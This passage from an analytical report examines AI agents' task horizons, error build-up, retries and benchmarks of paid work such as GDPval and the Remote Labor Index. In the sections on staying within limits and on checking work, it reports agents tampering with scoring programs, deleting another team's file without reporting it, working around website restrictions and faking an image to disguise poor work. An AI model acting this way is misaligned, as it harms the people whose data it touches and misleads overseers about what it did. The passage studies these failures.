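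Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since sounded more optimistic. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports an interview in which he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. He did not claim that the process runs by itself. Both accounts could be true if AI sped up the work considerably between October and late November, or if he was counting help that didn't show up in Google's overall measure of progress. Neither explanation would mean that agents were working without people.

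### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam uses these disclosures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He uses OpenAI's November report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to estimate the task length at which each company's agents succeed 80% of the time. He then estimates the 80% horizon that METR's method would give the same models, using the relationship between METR's horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. His second estimate is 33 times the first for OpenAI and 41 times the first for Google.

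He also compares both companies with the best model available on September 1, for which the index implies a horizon of 26.7 hours. Working backwards from his ratios gives the lengths involved, assuming that he uses the same in-house horizons throughout:

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| In-house 80% horizon | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Index-based horizon of the same models | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
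| Ratio | 33 | 41 |
| Ratio using the best model's 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |

The *AI 2027* scenario, one of the forecasts he criticizes, gives ratios of 111 and 114. He adds that OpenAI's in-house 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the METR trend predicts.

A rough estimate from OpenAI's success rates puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes in October, close to Naam's 12. To get this figure, we can place the two bands at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's curve through them. The same method gives 13 minutes for March, so the 80% horizon hardly grew in seven months. But the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months, which is well within the range of METR's estimates over the years.

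The two horizons diverge because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. A flatter curve reaches 80% only at much shorter task lengths, far outside the two-to-eight-hour range that the data cover. If the October rate for the longer band had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes. At 38%, it would have been under 7 minutes. The 50% horizon would have stayed between 2 hours and 2 hours 21 minutes in either case. An in-house 80% horizon calculated this way is therefore very sensitive to small changes in the measured success rate, and so is any claim about its growth.

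The ratio between two time horizons also doesn't measure how much harder the longer tasks are. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, and both in-house horizons fall within that range. A slight improvement could raise the horizon of OpenAI's agents from 12 minutes to 30, which would cut Naam's ratio from 33 to 13.

### Objections to the ratios

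One of Naam's three objections to his own comparison is that ECI may be the wrong measure, and METR's results give this some support. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon at 50% success, which implies a horizon of about 5.4 hours at 80% success. That is a fifth of the 26.7 hours that Naam gets from ECI for September. The two estimates rest on different tasks, so they are only loosely comparable. But if ECI overstates the horizons of OpenAI's and Google's models by the same factor of five, his ratios fall to about 7 and 8.

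Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors, in which case their data understate what the best agents can do. Anthropic has reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, a decision Naam calls irresponsible.

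This objection is partly valid for the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model anywhere with agents at OpenAI and Google, but not for the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with themselves. The 26% figure also doesn't show that Claude works alone. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude gave some of the ratings behind the figure.

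The last objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to fix a method that can't work. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but nobody removes them from real work. If a tenth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 26 minutes instead of 16. If a fifth were impossible, it would be about 44 minutes. These are large corrections, but more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks would have to be impossible for the horizon to reach the 6.6 hours in Naam's comparison.

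Comparing success rates directly avoids the long extrapolation to 80%. A model with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours should complete about 89% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour band, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% on their own. Shortening the index-based horizon by a factor of five lowers the expected rate to 68%. The remaining gap would close if about a third of the tasks were impossible, or if OpenAI's task lengths are based on experts who know the code. Counting each expert hour as five newcomer hours, the low end of METR's finding, lowers the expected rate from 68% to 34%, below the agents' 46%.

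Naam's ratios are therefore probably much too high, and the in-house data may not contradict METR's measurements. But he is still right to warn that a forecaster who takes a 27-hour horizon to mean that an agent can do three days of an OpenAI researcher's work unsupervised will badly overestimate how often it succeeds.

### Valuable agents that still need people

These corrections don't change what OpenAI's researchers experienced. An impossible task still takes up someone's time, and a task that would take a newcomer a long time is still only an afternoon's work for the person delegating it. In October, a researcher who gave an agent half a day's work and left it unsupervised would more often than not have come back to something unfinished or wrong.

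The researchers still valued the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. That is easy to say when the question is hypothetical, and losing colleagues for three months is easier than losing them for good. But OpenAI also valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices. If agents are worth close to this much while finishing fewer than half of such tasks alone, then at least in AI research, they have become economically very valuable before they can work reliably on their own.

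People were still supplying most of the judgment. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, although they said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In METR's tests, staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output of OpenAI's agents in the September report. More reliable coding alone would not remove the need for people to decide what is worth coding.

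Agents may not need intervention for much longer on tasks of a few hours. If the odds of success keep growing as they did between March and October, agents will finish about 80% of tasks in both bands without intervention by September 2027, and 95% of the longer ones by around the middle of 2028. These dates assume that the improvement came entirely from better agents, but OpenAI's figures can't rule out that some of it came from better choices about what to delegate.

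## Experiments on how errors build up over long tasks

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, and how quickly those chances add up affects how much agents must improve before people can leave them to work alone for a week or a month. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In this model, an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, however far it has got. As in METR's measurements, the minutes measure how long a person would need for the task, not the agent's running time.

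### The half-life model

If an agent has the same chance of getting through each hour, its chance of completing a whole task is that number multiplied by itself once for every hour. Success therefore halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, the half-life *h*. For a task of length *t*, the chance of success is:

*S* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The half-life is the same as METR's 50% horizon. An agent with a 27-hour half-life would complete half of 27-hour tasks, a quarter of 54-hour tasks and an eighth of 81-hour tasks. Rearranging the formula gives a horizon of *h* × log₂(1/*p*) at any success rate *p*, where *h* is the half-life. The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the half-life and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 of it, which for this agent would be 8.7 hours and about 23 minutes.

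The half-life would have to grow 69-fold for the 99% horizon to reach 27 hours. That is about six doublings, which would take about 22 months at the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues estimate.

Ord reasons that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more steps. This assumes that the agent can't recover from a failed step, and that its risk of failing in the next hour is the same after ten hours of progress as at the start. Both assumptions are questionable. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts, newer models seemed much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the action that had just failed.

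METR's data also contradict the constant-risk model's prediction that the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. In Kwa and colleagues' results, it was only a quarter to a sixth as long, which means that agents fail more of the shorter tasks than the model predicts.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Nine months after proposing the model, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that it was probably wrong. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail. The curve adds a shape parameter, *k*:

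*S* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, and when it is above 1, the risk rises. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6, and *k* changed little as models improved. For people, *k* was about 0.37. On tasks ten times as long as their own 50% horizons, people would therefore succeed about 20% of the time and agents about 6%.

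This table shows what a 27-hour horizon at 50% implies under each curve:

| | Constant risk | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 84 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Success on a 270-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
| Months until the 99% horizon reaches 27 hours | 22 | 37 | 28 |

A risk of failure that falls during a task helps agents complete very long tasks but makes 99% reliability harder to reach, because failures are concentrated at the start, where they affect even short tasks. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and the two differ most where there is least data. Ord reports a twentyfold difference between their 99% horizons, larger than the difference in the table, and calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

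The risk of failure may also only appear to fall, because averages combine tasks that suit the agent with tasks that don't. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half, which suit it better, and that the risk is constant within every task. The agent completes 74% of four-hour tasks, so a single constant risk would predict 54% at eight hours (74% of 74%). It actually completes 60%, because the tasks that suit it make up most of its successes at longer lengths. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent gets more reliable as it works.

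Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves of success rate against task length can't show that the risk of failure falls during a task, however precise they are, because a mix of easier and harder tasks could produce the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate the two explanations. If tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, an agent that completes one of them once will usually complete it again.

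Zhao used this agreement between attempts to correct the estimates from METR's data and found no evidence that risk falls. Risk seemed to rise for all five of the best models in METR's original dataset. The evidence was weaker in the second dataset, where risk seemed to rise for three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way. When Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people on, the result disappeared for all ten of the best models in the second dataset.

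Even these corrected estimates assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next step. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

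The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, which added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words) for Qwen3-8B. So a long task can be harder from the first step, in addition to having more steps. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B only the second half of the long task, starting from the correct midpoint, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. Neither model was at the frontier and the task didn't involve tools, so the size of the effect may be very different for the best agents. But the result means that forecasters can't treat a month of work as a string of one-hour tasks without further evidence.

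### Experiments on longer tasks

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) varied the number of steps directly. The study covers 10,664 attempts by nine models at artificial tasks of up to 32 steps, such as tracking account balances. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step fitted the results better than a straight-line decline or a sudden collapse.

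The task closest to real agent work was to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to inspect each link before the next one became visible. Five of the nine models had these success rates:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
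| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |

The half-life model assumes a constant risk of failure at each step, so doubling the number of steps should square the success rate. Qwen2.5 72B should have fallen from 87% at eight steps to 76% at 16, but it fell to 13%. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B should both have fallen to 45%, but they also did much worse. Every measured rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 attempts. Still, on this task the stronger models clearly declined faster than the half-life model predicts.

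Mittal also offers less convincing evidence that risk rises during an attempt. The share of steps done correctly fell from 58% in the first third of long attempts to 44% in the last third. But the models rarely recovered from an error, so one early mistake could make all the later steps wrong. The share of correct steps would then fall even if the chance of making a first mistake were the same at every step.

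The study's projections for real work don't follow from the average reliability it reports. Mittal gives an average of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success at eight steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%, and to the 100th power it is practically zero. A 42% success rate at eight steps would need a reliability of about 0.90 per step, and 24% at 100 steps would need almost 0.99. The mismatch may arise because Mittal projected each combination of model and task separately and averaged the results. In that case, nearly all the successes at 100 steps would come from combinations that hardly ever fail, and we could learn little about a typical agent from the projections.

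None of Mittal's models is close to the current frontier. The three proprietary ones (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) were small, cheap models even when they came out, and the six open ones date from 2024. Their collapse within 16 steps is therefore almost no evidence of how far the best agents can get today. The experiment is more useful for testing explanations of the collapse. When the models could see a shorter record of earlier steps, their success fell faster, which suggests that a long history wasn't the main problem. Zhao found that longer instructions hurt performance, but those instructions contained extra material to search through, whereas Mittal's shorter record left out some of the model's own earlier work.

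*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-source models on more realistic work. Its 396 tasks covered software, web research and document processing, and would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to more than two hours. The models attempted each task three times in each of two setups, for a total of 23,392 attempts, and received partial credit for completed subtasks. The average score in software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.71.

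A half-life measured in human hours would therefore differ greatly between the two fields. Reading five long documents takes a person much longer than reading one, but it may take an agent only a few more actions. Khanal and colleagues recorded the expected number of agent actions separately for this reason.

They describe the overall decline in reliability as faster than linear, which doesn't rule out a constant risk. Each of their length bands covers tasks several times as long as the one before, so even a constant risk could produce growing drops from band to band.

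Some failures looked more like a breakdown than an accumulation of small errors. Khanal and colleagues looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress and begins, for example, to repeat itself or invent tool outputs. They detected meltdowns from sudden disorder in the agent's choice of tools over five consecutive actions, a measure that might also catch some legitimate changes of approach. The strongest models of the ten tested had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to those models' more ambitious plans. Adding a simple memory of earlier events didn't improve any model's performance on long tasks, so if memory is the main limit on agents, this kind of addition may not be enough to overcome it.

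*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a similar pattern in Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to how full the model's working memory was. An owner who looked only at average profit would miss the risk of leaving such an agent alone for months.

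### When trying again helps

If failures are random, a company can get reliable results from an unreliable agent by letting it try again. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a perfect checker identifies any correct result. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the company gets a correct result 99.2% of the time. If the agent instead always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the other 20%, the success rate stays at 80% however many attempts it gets.

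Checking partway through would help even more with random failures. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 97.5% chance of getting through any given hour without failing. If someone could divide a 27-hour task into 27 equal parts, check each part perfectly and allow three attempts at each, the agent would complete the whole task 99.96% of the time instead of 50%. Few long projects divide this neatly, and METR deliberately chooses tasks that don't. But the example shows that better checking might make agents reliable well before their own error rates are low enough for them to work unchecked.

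The evidence suggests that failures are only partly random, which limits how much retries help. METR found that GPT-5 always completed about a third of tasks, never completed another third and sometimes completed the rest. If GPT-5 had even odds on each task in the last group, it would succeed on 50% of all the tasks with one attempt and 62.5% with three, and no number of attempts could take it past about 67%. If failures were fully independent, three attempts would succeed on 87.5%.

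Other data show the same tendency. Nguyen and Fithian found that agents in METR's data mostly either succeed on every attempt at a task or fail on every attempt, which implies that retries help less than they would if failures were random. Khanal and colleagues cite a customer-service test in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and completed 25% of tasks on all eight of eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 2%. This consistency helps on the tasks an agent can do, but it makes retries much less likely to succeed on the others.

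A real checker also makes mistakes. If it accepts one in ten wrong answers, the 99.2% in the first example falls to 97%, because it sometimes accepts a wrong answer before the agent reaches a right one.

### Reliability and capability

An agent that always fails the same tasks could still be useful if it recognized them and asked for help. Partly to measure whether agents can do this, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Besides success rates, they compared each agent's actions and resource use across repeated attempts. They also checked whether an agent's stated confidence matched its results, and whether it was more confident when it succeeded than when it failed.

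The researchers found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy had risen much more. The leading developers' models had similar scores, so no company seemed to have solved the problem. Consistency and predictability most needed improvement.

This is evidence that more capable models won't automatically be safe to leave unsupervised, but they may still be better at finishing tasks. Suppose an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 80%. Its score for consistent outcomes falls from 0.64 to 0.36, because failing 90% of the time is more consistent than succeeding 80% of the time. An employer would still much prefer the agent that succeeds 80% of the time. METR's high-reliability horizons are based on how often agents succeed, so they could keep growing quickly even if Rabanser and colleagues' scores barely move.

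### Staying within limits

An agent can also complete a task in a way its owner would never have allowed. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the program that scores the work, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

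Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

Giving an agent more freedom therefore doesn't have to lead to cheating, and developers can evidently do a lot to reduce it. But even low rates matter when agents do large amounts of work. An agent with a constant 0.8% chance of cheating on each run would be more likely than not to cheat at least once in 100 runs. The rate in a workplace could be lower if the scenarios offer unusually tempting shortcuts, or higher if longer jobs offer more of them.

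Cheating also weakens the case for retries. An ordinary failure is usually easy to detect, so the agent can try again, but tampering with the test makes a failure look like a success. METR has people review suspicious runs before it calculates a time horizon, but a company that relies only on automatic tests might accept the same runs as finished work.

Agents have crossed limits outside artificial scenarios too. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. An agent working alone can fail a task by stopping at a restriction, so an agent that works around the restriction would score higher on a measure that counts only completed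 tasks.

### When agents might complete month-long tasks

A forecast posted to an online forum in February 2026 estimated that agents would have a 50% chance of completing a month-long plan by around January 2029. It defined a month as 160 hours of human work and assumed that the length of task agents could complete half the time would start at five hours and double every seven months. Reaching 160 hours would therefore take five doublings, or 35 months.

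Both assumptions now look too slow. The forecast's trend would have reached about 12 hours by November 2026, but METR reported up to 27 hours. Starting from 27 hours moves the date up to about May 2028, even at the old growth rate. If the doubling time is also shortened to 3.6 months, the date moves to about August 2027.

Even odds are a low standard for work that nobody is supervising. At the faster rate, the dates for higher success rates are:

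| Success rate on a 160-hour task | Constant risk | METR's logistic curve | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | August 2027 | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| 80% | February 2028 | May 2028 | June 2028 |
| 99% | June 2029 | December 2029 | September 2030 |

The choice of curve has little effect on the date at 80%, but at 99% it moves the date by more than a year. All these dates assume that METR's trend continues for tasks longer than any METR has. METR (2026) also points out that most work that takes people months requires collaboration, while its tasks are self-contained.

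OpenAI's in-house results suggest a date a few months later than the forum forecast's. Its October figures imply a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. If that horizon keeps doubling every five months, agents will have even odds of completing a 160-hour task in about May 2029. OpenAI's time estimates may assume a person who already knows the code, but a month of such a person's work is also what an employer would want an agent to take over.

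## Tests of AI on paid work, and the economic record so far

Time horizons measure how long a task an agent can finish, but not whether anyone would pay for the result. Researchers have built two tests to find out. In GDPval, experts rated the work of OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 as at least equal to a professional's 84.9% of the time. In the Remote Labor Index, the same model produced work that a client would accept on only 6.3% of projects. A forecast of economic AGI would depend heavily on which of these figures it used.

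### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it includes the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. The 44 occupations, which include social worker, film editor and real estate agent, pay about $3 trillion a year in total.

Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, based on their own work. Each task is a request for a specific piece of finished work, often with reference files attached. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field investigators' reports into a single report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

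OpenAI grades models on 220 of these tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation rank two or more unlabeled pieces of work, which takes over an hour per comparison. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the AI's work to the professional's or calls a tie. The experts could sometimes guess who had produced the work, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, perhaps because they judged style and relevance as well as correctness.

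Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the first results, from autumn 2025, at 47.6%. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) put the top score at 74% by February 2026, and in April OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9%. Ties count in the AI's favor, so a score of 50% is slightly below parity. The 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. With the same share of ties, two equally good professionals would each win 43% of the time and score 57%.

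More recent results mostly compare models with each other. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports Elo ratings from a version of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol is 254 points above GPT-5.5, which on the usual Elo scale means that a judge would prefer its work about 81% of the time. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first. Models have kept improving since April, but these ratings include no human work, so they don't show how today's best models compare with professionals.

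### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of jobs that freelancers had already done for clients, whereas GDPval's tasks are exercises modeled on real work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers from Upwork, a large online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After checking 550 projects, they kept 240, in fields such as product design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $632.60. A few large jobs raise these averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

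An agent receives the client's brief and files and must return everything the client ordered. Evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Chance alone could produce similar agreement, because nearly everything failed in the early rounds. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time.

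The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave that month's best score as 16.1%, slightly above the leaderboard's current figure. A rate of 15.8% is about 38 of the 240 projects, up from six. With so few projects, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 12% and 21%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so today's best agents would probably do better.

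Some of the increase came from giving agents more time, software and money. The first agents had one hour and a budget of $30 per project. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. But Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software, so much of the later improvement probably came from better models.

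### Why the same model scores 85% and 6%

Projects in the Remote Labor Index take about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but length alone can't explain the gap in scores. Suppose GPT-5.5 completes 84.9% of seven-hour tasks. If its risk of failure per hour is constant, it would complete about 51% of 28.9-hour tasks. METR's curve, with the slope used earlier for the 27-hour agent, gives 62%. Both estimates are far above the observed 6%.

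A third test makes length look even less important. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, consists of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. These were the best scores when Brand and Burnham compared the tests in February 2026:

| Test | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 4% |

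The shortest tasks were not the easiest, partly because Mercor had deliberately made its tasks hard for AI. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' success rate within the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects got longer. Agents couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Agents succeeded too rarely to rule out a modest effect of length, but the result is another reason not to extend METR's software horizons to the whole economy.

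The type of file an agent has to produce probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the output is usually text or an Office file. The Remote Labor Index is mainly multimedia work, which agents often have to produce with graphical software. METR's much shorter horizons for on-screen tasks suggest that agents are particularly weak at using such software. The available software may also hold agents back. Brand and Burnham point out that the test's Linux computers can't run Photoshop or Fusion 360, so agents have to use less capable substitutes.

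Freelance projects also tend to have more parts that can go wrong. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. If an agent had an 85% chance of getting each of the six pieces right, independently of the others, it would complete the order 38% of the time. For the overall rate to be 6.3%, the chance for each piece would have to fall to 63%. In Scale Labs' analysis of early failures, 35.7% of the failed projects were incomplete and 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The most common fault, at 45.6%, was poor quality.

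Agents could correct some of these faults if they checked for them. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs in GDPval originally contained stray black squares, visible to anyone who opened the file. When OpenAI told the model to check its work carefully, the share of agents that looked at images of their own files rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares disappeared. In a related experiment, prompting raised the model's win rate by five percentage points.

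For the Remote Labor Index, the testers went further by adding a second agent that criticizes the first one's work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. They found that this improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own output. But an AI critic may miss the same faults as the first agent. When the testers tried replacing their human evaluators with an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. The actual 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge could discover only by opening it.

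The last difference is how good the work must be to count as a success. In GDPval, a flawed document can win if the professional's version is worse or just less attractive. Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI reveals little about how it gets experts to judge as paying customers would, instead of by appearance. In the Remote Labor Index, the AI's work has to match a professional's closely enough for a client to accept it, and work that falls just short scores the same as no work at all. Fable 5's engagement ring design was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the Center for AI Safety still considered it unprofessional because of its crude prongs. A jeweler might have fixed the prongs faster than designing a ring from scratch.

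The Remote Labor Index is therefore a better test of whether agents can work alone, while GDPval is a better test of how much they could help someone who checks their work. Patwardhan and colleagues modeled a professional who asks the AI for a draft, reviews it, tries again if necessary, and does the task personally if no draft is good enough. They estimated that this could save time and money. GPT-5.5's two scores fit the view that AI becomes valuable under supervision before it can work reliably alone, but they don't prove it, because the tests cover different kinds of work.

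Without supervision, even Fable 5, the best agent in July, might not have saved clients money. If it spent its full $150 budget on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average of $632.60. The real cost was lower because many projects didn't use the full budget, but the client would also have to identify the acceptable results and pay someone to redo the rest.

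### Colleagues, changing instructions and responsibility

Both tests supply all the necessary information at the start, so missing context explains little of the difference between them. This is a limitation of both, because employees often have to work out what the boss wants, which files are out of date and whom to ask. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the request contained less context. APEX-Agents comes closer to office conditions by including duplicate files and material about unrelated clients.

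Neither test involves working with colleagues. GDPval leaves out tasks that require communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs with direct client contact, such as tutoring and customer service. An agent in these tests gets one brief, which never changes, and submits one set of files, whereas a freelancer might show the client a sketch on the first day and learn that the client wanted something else. The lack of feedback could also put agents at a disadvantage, since a single comment from the client might rescue a project that would otherwise fail.

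These tests also have no real consequences for mistakes. In GDPval, a model that makes a serious error in a client's tax calculation can at worst lose a comparison, just as it could for an ugly chart. An accountant who made that error might have to compensate the client. Neither headline score measures how bad an agent's worst failures are.

Neither score measures the share of the economy that AI could automate, because both tests exclude some kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out back-end software development, at which agents are comparatively good, because evaluators can't easily assess it in a web browser. GDPval leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on proprietary software or unwritten knowledge. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not mean that AI could replace whole professions. They expect professionals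 to spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it, as programmers already do.

### Freelance demand and job cuts

Clients can stop hiring freelancers long before an agent can finish a whole project alone. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports the data company Vollna's analysis of more than 2.2 million Upwork listings from 2025. Listings fell in 11 of 12 major categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

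Upwork's management has said that AI is reducing demand for contracts worth $500 or less. More than half the projects in the Remote Labor Index are that small, yet the best agent in the first round of testing completed only 2.5% of the index's projects. One likely explanation is that clients now do simple jobs themselves with a chatbot. For example, someone who used to pay a translator can ask ChatGPT for a draft and correct it. The translator loses the work, but a person still supervises the AI. Some of the decline may also have other causes.

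Demand for people who work with AI has grown at the same time. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, although average income per contract fell by 13%. *Work at the Frontier*, a November study by OpenAI and Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours of work in AI-related projects.

Employers attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. These cuts are equally hard to interpret. An employer might cut a job because an agent can do it alone or because AI helps the remaining staff get more done. It might also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

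### More code without more finished software

In software, coding agents have produced more code without more finished software, because human review became the bottleneck. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and has time to review 12. If agents triple the number of changes to 30, the team can still release only 12, a fifth more than before, and the other 18 join the review queue each week. Output could even fall if the agents' changes take longer to review than a colleague's.

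The team could remove the bottleneck by letting agents release their own changes, but only if it trusted them to catch their own mistakes. More reliable agents would then raise output more than faster ones. How much more depends on the cost of checking the agents' work, which economic models of supervised AI include.

### Why revenue can't settle the order

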